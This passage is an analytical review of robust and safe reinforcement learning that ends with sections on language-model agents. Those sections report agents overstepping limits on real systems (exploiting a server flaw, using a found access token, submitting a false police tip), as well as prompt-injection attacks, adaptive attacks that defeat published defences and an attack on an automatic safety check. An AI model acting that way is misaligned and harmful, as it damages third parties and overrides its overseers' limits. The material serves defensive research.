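max over π of min over ν of [ J_r(π, ν) − λ max( 0, m − J_u(π, ν) ) ]

The last term, which they call a rectified penalty, penalizes the agent only for falling short of the requirement. If a policy meets the requirement against every opponent, the penalty is always 0, and the opponent can only reduce the reward. If some opponent can make the policy violate the requirement, a large λ makes doing so worthwhile for that opponent.

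In the example of blocking and cutting in, the penalty applies to any cost above 2. With λ = 10, the fast policy scores 9 − 10 = −1, the steady policy 4 and the slow policy 3, so the agent correctly chooses the steady policy. With any λ below 5, it would still choose the fast one, so λ must be large enough. Raising λ further does no harm here, unlike with the plain weighted sum.

The learning method extends RH-UCRL, which *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) introduced for problems without a safety limit. Both methods separate two sources of uncertainty. The agent may lack data about f, which practice can remedy, or the world may be noisy, which practice can't change. Several neural networks learn to predict the next state. Their disagreement measures the lack of data, while the spread that each network predicts measures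 the noise. The disagreement defines a range of plausible models around the average prediction. Training then repeats these steps:

1. Play an episode with the current policies of the agent and the opponent, and record the states and both players' actions.
2. Retrain the networks on all the data so far.
3. Choose the agent's policy with the best penalised score against its worst opponent, using the most favourable plausible models.
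4. Choose the opponent's policy that most reduces this agent's penalised score, using the least favourable plausible models.

The third step leads the agent to try behaviour that might turn out well, and the fourth leads the opponent to try attacks that might work. As data accumulate, the range of plausible models shrinks. The agent may break the limit during training, which therefore has to take place where violations do no real harm. Whoever runs the training must also control the opponent, or at least see its actions.

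Ganguly and colleagues tested the method on two standard simulations. On CartPole, the cost was the cart's distance from the centre, with a limit of 30, and the opponent disturbed the speeds of the cart and the pole. RHC-UCRL came close to the maximum reward of 500 after about 4,000 episodes and stayed below the limit. RH-UCRL earned slightly less reward and exceeded the limit persistently after about 1,000 episodes. On Pendulum, where the agent incurs a cost whenever the pendulum drops too low, RHC-UCRL stayed within its limit and RH-UCRL did not, but RH-UCRL earned more reward. These results show that the penalty works on small problems, but not that it works better than other ways of enforcing a limit, because the only comparison was with RH-UCRL, which isn't designed to enforce one.

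### What the bounds cover

The theory concerns two totals over T episodes. Regret is again the total shortfall in worst-case reward, now measured against the best safe policy. Violation adds up how far each episode's expected safety score falls short of m, and safe episodes can't cancel out unsafe ones. Apart from constants, Ganguly and colleagues give these bounds:

regret ≤ (L_r + λL_u) × βᴴCᴴ × H^1.5 × √(TΓ)

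violation ≤ L_u × βᴴCᴴ × (1 + α) × H^1.5 × √(TΓ)

L_r and L_u measure how sharply the reward and the safety score can change. Γ measures how hard the dynamics are to learn, and β measures the width of the plausible range. C is greater than 1 and grows with the sensitivity of the dynamics and the policies.

Both bounds include √T explicitly, but they also depend on T through λ and α. The theorem sets λ to T^κ, with κ between 0 and ½, so the regret bound grows faster than √T. The factor α allows for a violation of a constant divided by λ in every episode, which adds a term proportional to T^(1−κ) to the violation bound. A higher κ therefore tightens the violation bound but loosens the regret bound. With κ = ¼, both grow at least as fast as T^(3/4), so halving either bound's average per episode takes about 16 times as many episodes.

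The factor βᴴCᴴ is a more serious problem because it grows exponentially with the length of an episode. Even if βC were only 1.1, the factor would be about 5 × 10²⁰ for the 500 steps of a full CartPole episode. The bound on violation would then be far larger than the worst possible violation of m per episode. The theorem shows that learning eventually succeeds if β and Γ grow slowly enough, but it can't explain why a few thousand episodes were enough in the experiments. RH-UCRL's bound has the same weakness.

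The violation bound also covers less than the stated aim, which is for the agent to meet the limit against the worst opponent. The bound counts violations only against the opponent that actually played. In the table above, a fast vehicle whose opponent always blocks the road has no violations, although another opponent could cause a cost of 3. This gap can probably be closed. The fourth step chooses an opponent that does nearly as much harm as possible to the penalised score, and with a large λ, such an opponent would cause a serious violation if one were possible. A bound for the worst opponent should then follow, with extra terms for the model error and for 1/λ. But this argument holds only if the fourth step finds the true minimum, and in practice gradient descent on a neural network may miss it, as Liu and colleagues' cost attack did with the drone.

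Li and colleagues published a method in 2023 for reinforcement learning with safety constraints under explicit adversarial dynamics. In it, an opponent changes the next state, and the safety limit must hold against that opponent. Ganguly and colleagues later described their own paper as the first, to their knowledge, on this problem. It is more plausible that their method, RHC-UCRL, has the first bounds on regret and violation for an agent that has to learn the dynamics while under attack. The 2023 convergence proof gives no such bounds. The safety limits in the two papers also differ, since one applies to every step and the other to the expected total.

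RHC-UCRL handles an attacker and an unknown model together, but only in the environment where it trains. Its set of plausible models shrinks towards the dynamics of that environment. If the vehicle's tyres wear out later, the true dynamics may lie outside that set, where the theorem no longer applies. Covering that case would require both a safety limit and an uncertainty set that stays wide after training, as in a robust Markov game.

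### Attacks that build up over time

Attackers can also link their disturbances from one step to the next, as Liang and colleagues showed for agents without a safety limit. *TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, February 2026) presents a defence for agents with a safety limit. In its threat model, the attacker falsifies observations within a fixed budget ε, and a cap restricts how much the disturbance can change between steps. The cap grows at every step by a fraction of the size of the last disturbance. If that fraction is a tenth and the attacker always uses the full budget, the cap reaches 2ε, the largest possible change, within 20 steps and then no longer has any effect.

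The defence has two parts. The first estimates the highest future cost that false readings could cause:

Q_c(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ × expected value of [ max over a′ in Ω(s′) of Q_c(s′, a′) ]

Ω(s′) contains every action that some permitted reading could trigger in the next state s′. The agent must keep its worst-case cost within its budget. The calculation ignores the link between disturbances, which makes it more cautious. The second part makes the agent's rewards less predictable from one step to the next, so an attacker who studies past rewards learns less from them.

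For the main test, the TCRL researchers used an attacker that minimises estimated reward minus λ times estimated cost, with λ below 1. They call this the worst case, but it is a single attacker optimising one weighted sum. The table compares safety costs under this attack and under Liu and colleagues' cost attack, for TCRL and for an agent trained against the cost attack.

| Task | TCRL, weighted-sum attack | TCRL, cost attack | Trained on cost attack, weighted-sum attack | Trained on cost attack, cost attack |
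|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, circle | 3.84 | 15.56 | 25.32 | 8.58 |
| Ball, run | 1.56 | 6.62 | 29.32 | 4.58 |
| Car, circle | 2.38 | 7.58 | 2.80 | 2.74 |
| Car, run | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.44 |

TCRL had the lower cost in all four tasks under the weighted-sum attack, but the higher cost in all four under the cost attack. Its cost under the cost attack was at least three times as high as under the supposed worst case.

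The weighted-sum attack wasn't the worst case for reward either. TCRL earned more under this attack than without any attack in every task, for example 900 instead of 760 in the car-running task. Xu and colleagues attribute the increase to the agent's cautious policy, but it also shows that their attacker failed to lower the reward, which was half of its task. TCRL may well resist linked attacks, but a convincing test would train one attacker to raise the cost and another to lower the reward, both against the finished agent.

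## Benchmarks that apply several disturbances at once

Results like TCRL's are hard to compare with those of other methods because researchers usually test a new method on tasks they chose, against the disturbance they designed it to handle. A benchmark tests many methods on the same tasks and disturbances. *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) is an early benchmark for robust reinforcement learning, with six simulated control tasks in which only the environment changes. Later benchmarks cover more kinds of disturbance.

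### Robust-Gymnasium

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) includes over sixty tasks, such as robot walking, robot arm control, maze navigation, tasks with safety limits and tasks for several cooperating agents. A disturbance can change the state or reward the agent observes, the action it takes, or the environment itself. It can be random noise, a deliberate attack, a change in the robot's body or an outside change such as wind. Users can combine disturbances and choose how often they occur.

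Ordinary agents quickly lost reward as random noise in their observations or actions grew, especially if they had trained without it. Methods designed for robustness struggled too. OMPO, which is designed to handle changing dynamics, did much worse on a four-legged robot when gravity and wind varied than when they stayed fixed. Gravity swung between its normal value and twice that, and the wind rose and fell in step with it, so the test never combined strong wind with normal gravity.

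Gu and colleagues call many of their disturbances attacks, but most are Gaussian noise. The main exception is an experiment in which a language model attacker received the four-legged robot's state and reward and returned a falsified observation within set limits. This harmed an ordinary agent more than uniform noise did. A stronger attack probably exists, because the prompt asked for only slight changes and the language model did not train against the agent. The experiment left the robot's physics unchanged.

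### How RobustRLlib compares methods

The largest comparison so far, *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, October 2026), covers 17 robust methods and 6 ordinary ones. Some learn online, by practising in a simulator, and others learn offline, from a fixed set of recorded data. The tests use 273 configurations, each specifying what changes, how and by how much.

| Part | Configurations | What changes |
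|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | 220 | One factor at a time, in walking, manipulation, navigation and driving tasks |
| Separate sources | 44 | Observations, actions, dynamics, delays or training rewards of a one-legged hopper |
| Remaining tests | 9 | Includes several sources at once |

Chen and colleagues' main comparison covers 20 of the 23 methods. For the walking robots, they changed gravity, body shape or motor strength by 10 per cent in either direction at the mildest of four levels and 40 per cent at the harshest. They trained each method five times with different random seeds, froze the resulting policies and ran each for 20 episodes per condition.

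To compare tasks with different rewards, they convert the average return R into a score:

S = 100 × (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

For the hopper, R_min is −20.27, the return of a random policy, and R_max is 3,234.3, the return of an expert. A return of 1,607 therefore scores 50. Scores can fall below 0 or rise above 100. In some tasks, R_max is the return an ordinary method earned without disturbances, so a score of 100 doesn't always mean expert performance.

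All methods are measured against the same two reference values for a task, which avoids a problem that arises when each agent is measured against itself. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) divided each agent's result under attack by its result without one. On that measure, a poorly trained spacecraft-landing agent did 28 to 47 per cent better under attack. Mohan and colleagues rightly warn against calling this robustness, since the agent was bad at the task to begin with.

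### How much the robust methods gained

As a group, the robust methods scored 10.3 points higher than the ordinary ones at the mildest disturbance level and 5.1 points higher at the harshest. Both groups' scores fell as the disturbances grew.

Part of this lead comes from the ordinary algorithms that the robust methods build on. For example, all three offline methods that generate possible futures build on IQL, a strong ordinary method. They beat the average ordinary method by 9.8 points but IQL by only 2.5. The table gives both comparisons for each family. The comparison with the base algorithm includes only methods whose base algorithm was also tested, so it covers one to three methods per family.

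| Family | Lead over the average ordinary method | Gain over its own base algorithm | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, changed learning rule | 9.5 | 5.5 | 2.8 to 8.3 |
| Online, changed training environment | 9.6 | 6.6 | 3.8 to 9.6 |
| Offline, changed learning rule | 2.9 | 3.8 | 0.8 to 6.4 |
| Offline, changed training data | 7.6 | −0.1 | −2.7 to 2.1 |
| Offline, generated futures | 9.8 | 2.5 | −0.3 to 4.9 |

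The online gains are fairly convincing, though some of the improvement may come from extra training. ATLA and its variant ATLA-SA, which train against falsified observations, ran for about 5 million training steps, compared with 2 million for PPO, their base algorithm. Chen and colleagues kept this difference because the original ATLA experiments had it.

### Which method led on each source

On the hopper, DR-SAC was the best online method when the dynamics changed or the robot's actions took effect late. It trains with gravity, body shape and motor strength varied at random by up to 10 per cent. ATLA-SA-PPO was best when observations or actions were disturbed. This method extends ATLA with a memory of the last 100 steps and a penalty for changing its behaviour in response to false readings. The best offline method depended on the source of the disturbance.

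Chen and colleagues conclude that the disturbance a method is meant to handle does not reliably predict where it does best. I think this is slightly too pessimistic for the online methods. DR-SAC is meant to handle changed dynamics and ATLA-SA-PPO false observations, and each led on its own target. The unexpected results came from disturbed actions and delays, which none of the 17 methods targets. Still, targeting a disturbance does not guarantee success, since the method of Pinto and colleagues also targets dynamics and did not lead there.

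There is another reason to doubt ATLA-SA-PPO's lead on the observation tests. Two of the five use an attack that looks for the false reading that most changes the agent's action. According to the paper's appendix, this attack requires a network without memory, and Chen and colleagues don't explain how they applied it to ATLA-SA-PPO. The other three tests add random noise.

### Several changes at once

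Chen and colleagues then combined disturbances for two robots, using ranges based on earlier work on moving robots from simulation to reality. The hopper faced all of these in the same episode:

- friction, body mass and motor strength drawn at random
- a push of 119 newtons on the torso every 625 steps
- random noise in the motor commands
- a delay of one or two steps before each command took effect

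The second robot, an arm that pushes an object to a goal, faced changed masses, joint damping and motor strength, sensor noise, irregular control timing and a goal moved by 25 centimetres. Some of the ranges were very wide, with the mass of the arm's links varying from 0.03 to 32 times normal.

The combined tests covered only ATLA-SA-PPO and RORL, which Chen and colleagues considered the strongest online and offline methods, respectively. Combined disturbances cut both methods' scores to less than half of their nominal values and lowered them more than any single disturbance did.

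The combined loss doesn't show that the disturbances made each other worse. Delays alone lowered the hopper's score by about two thirds, and changed dynamics alone lowered it even more, so either disturbance was enough to bring it below half. Changed dynamics also reduced the arm's score the most, followed by the moved goal, which reduced it by about a quarter. To find out whether the disturbances interact, we would have to compare the combined loss with what the separate losses predict.

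### The same success rate with very different safety

In another test, a robot arm had to open a drawer by more than 30 centimetres without straining its joints. Chen and colleagues varied friction, mass, damping, motor response and delay, one at a time, beyond the ranges used in training. They counted an episode as safe if its total cost for approaching the joint limits was at most 20.

DR-PPO, which trains under randomly varied physics, and SPiDR-PPO both opened the drawer in 99.6 per cent of episodes. SPiDR-PPO stayed within the safety budget in 84 per cent of episodes, and DR-PPO in none. SPiDR trains with the cost budget and adds a penalty where models with different physics predict different next states. DR-PPO's training did not include the cost, so it gave the robot no incentive to protect its joints. The result is therefore a good reason to measure safety separately, but it doesn't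 show how much of SPiDR's advantage comes from its treatment of uncertainty. Testing a version of DR-PPO with the same cost budget would help show this.

The other robust safe method in the library, RAMU, assumes unfavourable transitions when it estimates both reward and cost. Chen and colleagues plot its results without giving exact figures. They report that only the robust safe methods, especially SPiDR, kept both performance and safety high on the drawer and on a walking humanoid. SPiDR had an advantage over RAMU in this comparison because it trained on varied physics, while RAMU trained only on the nominal task.

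When commands reached the humanoid 20 to 80 milliseconds late, the two policies with the highest scores kept it upright for the full 20 seconds in only about a quarter of episodes. SPiDR had the highest return and survival rate under these delays. These tests used three training seeds instead of five.

Chen and colleagues also tested π0.5, a newer version of the π0 model that Xing and colleagues used, on inserting a battery into a computer mouse. They measured performance by how closely the arm followed a recorded demonstration, not by how often it inserted the battery. π0.5 kept 95 per cent of its nominal performance under the largest change in gravity, but only 33 per cent under the strongest blur. Brightening the image changed the pixels seven times as much as blurring did, but barely reduced performance. As with the Atari agents, the size of the pixel change was a poor guide to the harm.

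### DROCO and two meanings of "dual"

A method that resists one carefully chosen disturbance can still perform much worse under a mild change of another kind. *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (Qiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents DROCO, a method for robots with little recorded data of their own but plenty from a similar system, such as an imperfect simulator. "Dual" refers to two differences in dynamics, one between the two training datasets and one between training and use, rather than to nature and an attacker.

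DROCO trains several models on the robot's own data to predict the next state. For each recorded step from the other system, it takes the lowest value among the predicted next states:

target = r + γ × min over i of V(s′ᵢ)

Here s′ᵢ is model i's prediction. The minimum often makes the values too low, so the full method can strengthen or weaken this caution. For steps from the robot itself, DROCO uses the ordinary target.

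Qiao and colleagues tested the finished policies on a simulated half-cheetah in three ways. They restricted its joints, changed its body shape, or moved it at each step to the nearby state with the lowest estimated value. The last is a deliberate attack on the true state. The table compares DROCO with two earlier methods, OTDF and IGDF.

| Disturbance | DROCO's loss | OTDF's loss | IGDF's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
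| Restricted joints, mildest level | 19.3% | over 50% | over 50% |
| Changed body shape, mildest level | 42.1% | 62.4% | 78.9% |
| Lowest-value state, largest size tested | 37.9% | 73.6% | 84.0% |

DROCO's score fell the least in every row. OTDF started higher, at 79.6 to DROCO's 67.4, but after the largest attack DROCO scored about 42 and OTDF about 21.

Yet DROCO lost slightly more performance under the mildest change of body shape than under the largest attack. Qiao and colleagues point out that the second set of training data included restricted joints but no changed bodies. The attack also resembles DROCO's training, which assumes the worst of several possible next states. As in the earlier cases, protection depended on which effects the training covered. The results come from one robot and one pair of datasets, and each test applied a single disturbance.

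### What the combined tests leave out

The disturbances in RobustRLlib's compound scenarios are all random draws, scheduled pushes or fixed changes, and none comes from an attacker. The library does contain attacks on observations and actions, but Chen and colleagues ran them only one at a time, with normal physics. RobustRLlib therefore doesn't measure how an agent copes when its model is wrong and someone is also trying to make it fail. Neither do the reported experiments in Robust-Gymnasium or RoAd-RL.

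Most of the software needed to test agents against several disturbances at once already exists, since RobustRLlib can stack disturbances in a chosen order. RoAd-RL could serve as a template for the test, because it tries every attack against every defence, for 192 combinations of agent, attack and defence. Its results showed that some defences do more harm than the attacks. Under attack, one driving agent kept its full score with no defence, but only about 15 per cent of it with a detector meant to replace suspicious observations. Smoothing observations over time, which Mohan and colleagues recommend, nearly halved the same agent's score.

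A first test could use the hopper and four methods: DR-SAC, ATLA-SA-PPO and their base algorithms, SAC and PPO. It would work as follows:

1. Train each method five times, with equal practice for methods that share a base algorithm, and freeze the policies.
2. Choose three levels of natural change (none, mild and harsh) and three attack budgets (none, small and large), which gives nine conditions.
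3. For each policy, train a new attacker in each of the six conditions that include an attack.
4. Run every policy in all nine conditions and report its reward and its safety cost separately.

Testing 20 policies this way takes 120 attackers. The attackers need to be new because, as with KataGo, beating old attackers is little evidence that a policy can withstand new ones. If the task has a safety limit, each condition needs a second attacker that tries to make the policy break it.

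The threat model should also specify whether the attacker knows about the natural change. An attacker with only the standard simulator would train on the nominal robot and then attack a worn one. The researchers could test this case by taking the attackers trained under normal physics and running them in the changed conditions without retraining them.

For each combination of natural change and attack, the interaction is

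S(both) − S(natural change only) − S(attack only) + S(neither)

where S is the policy's average score. For the vehicle that followed its sensor at the bridge, the interaction is 2.5 − 6 − 3.5 + 7 = 0. It is also 0 for the other two policies, which means that a designer could have worked out the last column of the bridge table from the first three.

Two disturbances together may lower a robot's score by more or less than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose a robot scores 100 normally, 80 with weak motors and 70 under false readings. If the losses add up, it will score 50 with both. But weak motors might stop it from recovering after a false reading, and its score might fall to 20, which is 30 points lower than the sum predicts (an interaction of −30). The interaction can also be positive, because if the false readings alone make the robot fall over at once, weak motors can hardly lower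 its score further. The test should therefore include attacks mild enough to leave room for a further loss.

If the interactions between disturbances were small across many tasks, designers could estimate performance under combined disturbances from the separate tests that benchmarks already run. They would need results for every candidate policy, not just the best performers in each test, or they could miss a policy like the detour at the bridge.

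## Language-model agents facing surprises and attackers

Testers can list what might change for a simulated hopper, such as gravity, body mass or sensor noise, but nobody can do this for an agent that works on the open web. Such an agent consists of a large language model, which is a neural network that produces text, and a program that connects the model to tools such as a web browser or a command line. The program gives the model the user's request and runs the tool named in the model's output. It then adds the result to the text and calls the model again, repeating this until the model's output ends the task. The agent will encounter websites that don't work as expected and pages that someone has written to mislead it.

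### Obstacles that nobody planted

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found four incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Breaking in was Claude's task in the simulation that the instructions described. Claude's nominal model was wrong, although nobody had tried to deceive it.

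In October 2026 the company reported milder cases, which came from ordinary work such as web searches and scientific analysis. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four kinds and describes their real-world impact as minimal. Park (2026), in a Korean summary of the report, gives examples like these:

| What the agent met | What it did |
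|---|---|
| A scientific tool on a university's server returned an error | Used a flaw in the server's software to run the calculation there |
| A practice form did not open | Went to the real form |
| A local government's map data required an access token | Found a token in the site's files and used it |
| The browsing tool limited the length of web addresses | Shortened the address with a free online service |

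In most of the cases, Claude can't finish a task in the permitted way and works around the restriction instead of stopping, a pattern that Anthropic calls persistence. Park relays a possible explanation from the report, which is that reinforcement learning sometimes rewards a model by mistake for exploiting a loophole, and the model may then use similar workarounds elsewhere.

The best-known case involved a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which had to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that one of the pages was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and that the model submitted a false tip on 18 July. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

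In many of these cases the agent was making progress on its task, so counting completed tasks can miss this kind of failure. Designers therefore have to measure harm separately from success, as with the tempting policies that Liu and colleagues studied.

It is hard to say how often Claude works around a restriction, because the October report gives neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs in which they occurred (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*). A rate is available for one much harsher test, in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21 per cent. With so few runs,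 the true rate under those conditions could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 35 per cent. The conditions were also unusual, because the model was asked to hack, had internet access and ran without the usual safeguards against cyberattacks.

Dividing the four earlier break-ins by the roughly 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched would be the opposite mistake. The resulting rate would be misleadingly low, because the search deliberately included a great many runs in which no such break-in could have happened. An accident rate is meaningful only for a stated range of tasks and conditions, much as a robustness guarantee holds only inside its uncertainty set.

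Afterwards, Anthropic switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that new monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The UK institute no longer leaves the internet on by default in its cyber tests.

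Rijo reports that Anthropic's new tooling blocked every case in the October report. Replaying old cases is better evidence here than it was for KataGo, because KataGo's attackers kept changing their tricks, while a broken website doesn't change in response to a monitor. But the replay is no guarantee, because the next Claude model may find workarounds that this one did not. Anthropic also thinks that clearer instructions about targets and permitted actions might have prevented some failures. Park notes that, according to the company, vague tasks come up every day in normal use, so it can't rely on clear instructions alone.

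### Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

Prompt injection means planting instructions in material that a language-model agent reads, so that the agent serves someone other than its user. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise an inbox, and one of the emails contains an instruction to forward the others to a stranger. The model receives the user's request and the emails as one long text. It has to work out which parts to follow and which to treat only as information, and it sometimes gets this wrong.

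An injection is a kind of false observation that can change what the agent is trying to do. The Atari attacker, who alters pixels, can only mislead the agent about the state of the game, and the agent still tries to win. A jailbreak is a different problem, in which the user tries to make the model break its designer's rules.

Indirect injections, which arrive in outside material, are harder to resist than injections in the user's own message. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that, by OpenAI's figures, one of the company's October 2026 models is 99.99 per cent robust against direct injection and 97.13 per cent robust against indirect injection. If robustness is the share of attacks that fail, nearly 3 in 100 indirect attacks succeed. Cross also mentions EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could leak data without any action by the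 user.

Anthropic's system cards, the technical reports that accompany its models, give rates for several settings. VentureBeat reported the figures for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and The Decoder reported those for the models that followed. The last four rows show results from a test by Gray Swan, a security firm.

| Model | Setting | Attempts | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, no safeguards | 200 | 0% |
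| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Fable 5 | Gray Swan's test | 15 | 2.8% |
| Mythos 5 | Gray Swan's test | 15 | 2.6% |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan's test | 15 | 2.0% |

Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in one setting but failed to resist most in another, so a single attack success rate for a model is little help in deciding where to deploy it. Newer models do better. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 (2026) reports large gains in resisting attacks in coding, computer use and browsing, and no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. But attacks still succeed in a test by the security company PromptArmor that uses long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*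 reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which had withstood every other benchmark the company knew of.

### What repeated attempts do to a small rate

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 0.01, this is 9.6 per cent after 10 attempts, 63 per cent after 100 and 99.3 per cent after 500.

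By the same formula, an agent that fails by chance on 1 per cent of tasks has a 63 per cent chance of at least one failure in 100 tasks. The average failure rate is still a sensible measure when each accident does limited harm, because the total harm then grows in proportion to the number of tasks, and the operator can weigh it against the benefit. The average is a poor measure when a single accident could be disastrous, or when an attacker needs to succeed only once, as in stealing a password, and can keep trying until then.

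In practice, attempts are rarely independent. With a success rate of 17.8 per cent on one attempt, the formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ gives 79 per cent after 8 attempts and almost 100 per cent after 200. Attacks on Opus 4.6 reached only 78.6 per cent after 200, probably because the success rate differs between scenarios. Some attacks work within a few tries, and others hardly ever work however often the attacker repeats them. If pᵢ is the rate in scenario i, the average chance of success after n attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, which is never higher than the formula's result for the average rate.

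Whether this helps the defender depends on what the attacker can choose. Suppose attacks succeed 1 per cent of the time on average across 100 scenarios. If the rate is 1 per cent in every scenario, 100 attempts at any one of them have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If the attack always works in one scenario and never in the other 99, an attacker confined to one randomly chosen scenario has only a 1 per cent chance, even after 100 attempts. But an attacker who can try all 100 scenarios is certain to find the weak one. Readers can't distinguish these cases if a laboratory reports only the average.

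A classifier that ends the task and alerts someone makes it harder to retry. Suppose each failed attempt gets the attacker shut out with probability d. The chance that the attacker ever succeeds is then

p / ( p + (1 − p)d )

If each attempt has a probability p = 0.01 of succeeding and each failed attempt has a probability d of being detected, the attacker's chance of succeeding before being detected is 9 per cent when d is 0.1 and 2 per cent when d is 0.5. So a monitor that misses half of all failed attacks can still help a lot if the attacker can't come back under another name. It helps much less against a planted web page. If the agents of 10,000 users read that page, the attacker has made 10,000 attempts without having to return, and only needs to remain undetected for a while.

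### Attackers who respond to the defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they had usually tested against a fixed list of known attacks or with general search methods that weren't adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker plenty of computing power and let it use the result of each attempt to adjust the next. Most defences then failed more than 90 per cent of the time.

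| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside material | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate detectors that flag suspicious text | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Another separate detector | 71% |
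| MELON | Runs the task again without the user's request and compares the actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

With fixed attacks, the rate had been as low as 1 per cent for the defences in the first two rows and 2 per cent for MetaSecAlign. More than 500 people also took part in a competition to break the defences. On a selected set of cases, the automatic search succeeded in 69 per cent, while the participants collectively succeeded in all.

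These rates don't predict how often an ordinary user will be attacked. In the tests of detectors, the attacker saw a confidence score after each attempt, which a stranger on the internet normally would not. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge this, since they wanted to know whether a defence can be broken at all, however much effort it takes. Still, the MELON result suggests that keeping a defence secret adds little protection, because the attack succeeded three times out of four without any knowledge of the defence.

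Like researchers working on images, Nasr and colleagues conclude that training on a fixed set of attacks fails. They find that training gives real protection only when it includes a continuing search for new attacks, and then only against the kinds of attack searched for. Even a search during training may not be enough. DataSentinel, another of the 12 defences, trains its detector against an opponent that tries to evade it, but Nasr and colleagues still got the model to do the attacker's task with more than 80 per cent accuracy, about as well as if there had been no defence.

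Laboratories have since started to train models against stronger opponents. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) presents a model that learned to attack other models through self-play. The company uses it to find weaknesses before release, and built it partly because its latest models had already reached the top of the commonly used robustness tests. Pinto and colleagues used the same approach on robots, on a much smaller scale. KataGo still lost to new attackers after nine rounds of such training, which is a reason for caution.

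How freely an attacker can adapt also matters. Anthropic tested its browser extension with an automatic attacker that tried and combined techniques already known to be effective. That is a much harder test than a fixed list of attacks, but a person may come up with a technique the automatic attacker doesn't have.

Something like this happened in August 2026 to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which has a setting that replaces requests for the user's approval with an automatic safety check. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that an outside firm ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed one attack for this agent, which succeeded in about 60 to 80 per cent of a small number of attempts.

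The two results are compatible. If the 72 scenarios were a random sample, no successes would still be consistent with a success rate of up to about 4 per cent in new scenarios drawn the same way. But Rehberger chose his scenario by looking for the agent's weak point, whereas natural surprises occur without such a search.

Rehberger's attack also contained no instruction to do anything harmful. The agent took the harmful step on its own while trying to complete an ordinary request that had run into difficulty. An attacker can therefore exploit the same persistence that led to the accidents on real websites, just by putting the right obstacle in the agent's way. The robot that won by lying on the ground exploited its victim similarly, using legal moves to create an unfamiliar situation.

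### Detectors that raise false alarms

A detector reads outside material before the agent does, or checks what the agent is about to do. It can fail on harmless text that is unlike its training data. Hao Li, Xiaogeng Liu and colleagues, who built the detector PIGuard, collected 339 harmless sentences containing words that are common in injections. On these sentences, the accuracy of existing detectors fell to about 60 per cent, close to chance. The detectors had apparently learned to rely on the words, much as the image classifiers relied on grass to recognise cows. PIGuard was trained to reduce such false alarms, and it also resisted Nasr and colleagues' attacks better than the other detectors did, though the attacks still succeeded 71 per cent of the time. One example can't show that fewer false alarms and better resistance to attack go together, but it would be worth testing whether a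 detector that relies less on superficial cues does better on both.

For the other detectors, the two aims conflict. Nasr and colleagues found that many successful injections looked like routine office notes. To catch these, a detector would have to flag many more harmless texts, and the detectors already raised more false alarms than the other defences.

Even a low rate of false alarms can be a nuisance, because attacks are rare. Suppose an agent's users visit a million pages, of which 100 contain an injection, and a detector catches 90 per cent of injections and flags 1 per cent of harmless pages. It will raise 90 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. If users start visiting different kinds of pages and this raises the false alarm rate to 5 per cent, there will be about 50,000 false alarms. Users or operators who see that many are likely to start ignoring the detector's alarms.

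A detector's false alarms may also cause a new failure by making workarounds more common. A blocked page is an obstacle to the agent, like a broken tool or a missing token, and Claude sometimes responded to those by looking for another way in. This effect is only a guess, but it would be easy to test by blocking harmless pages at random and counting how often the agent tries to get around the block.

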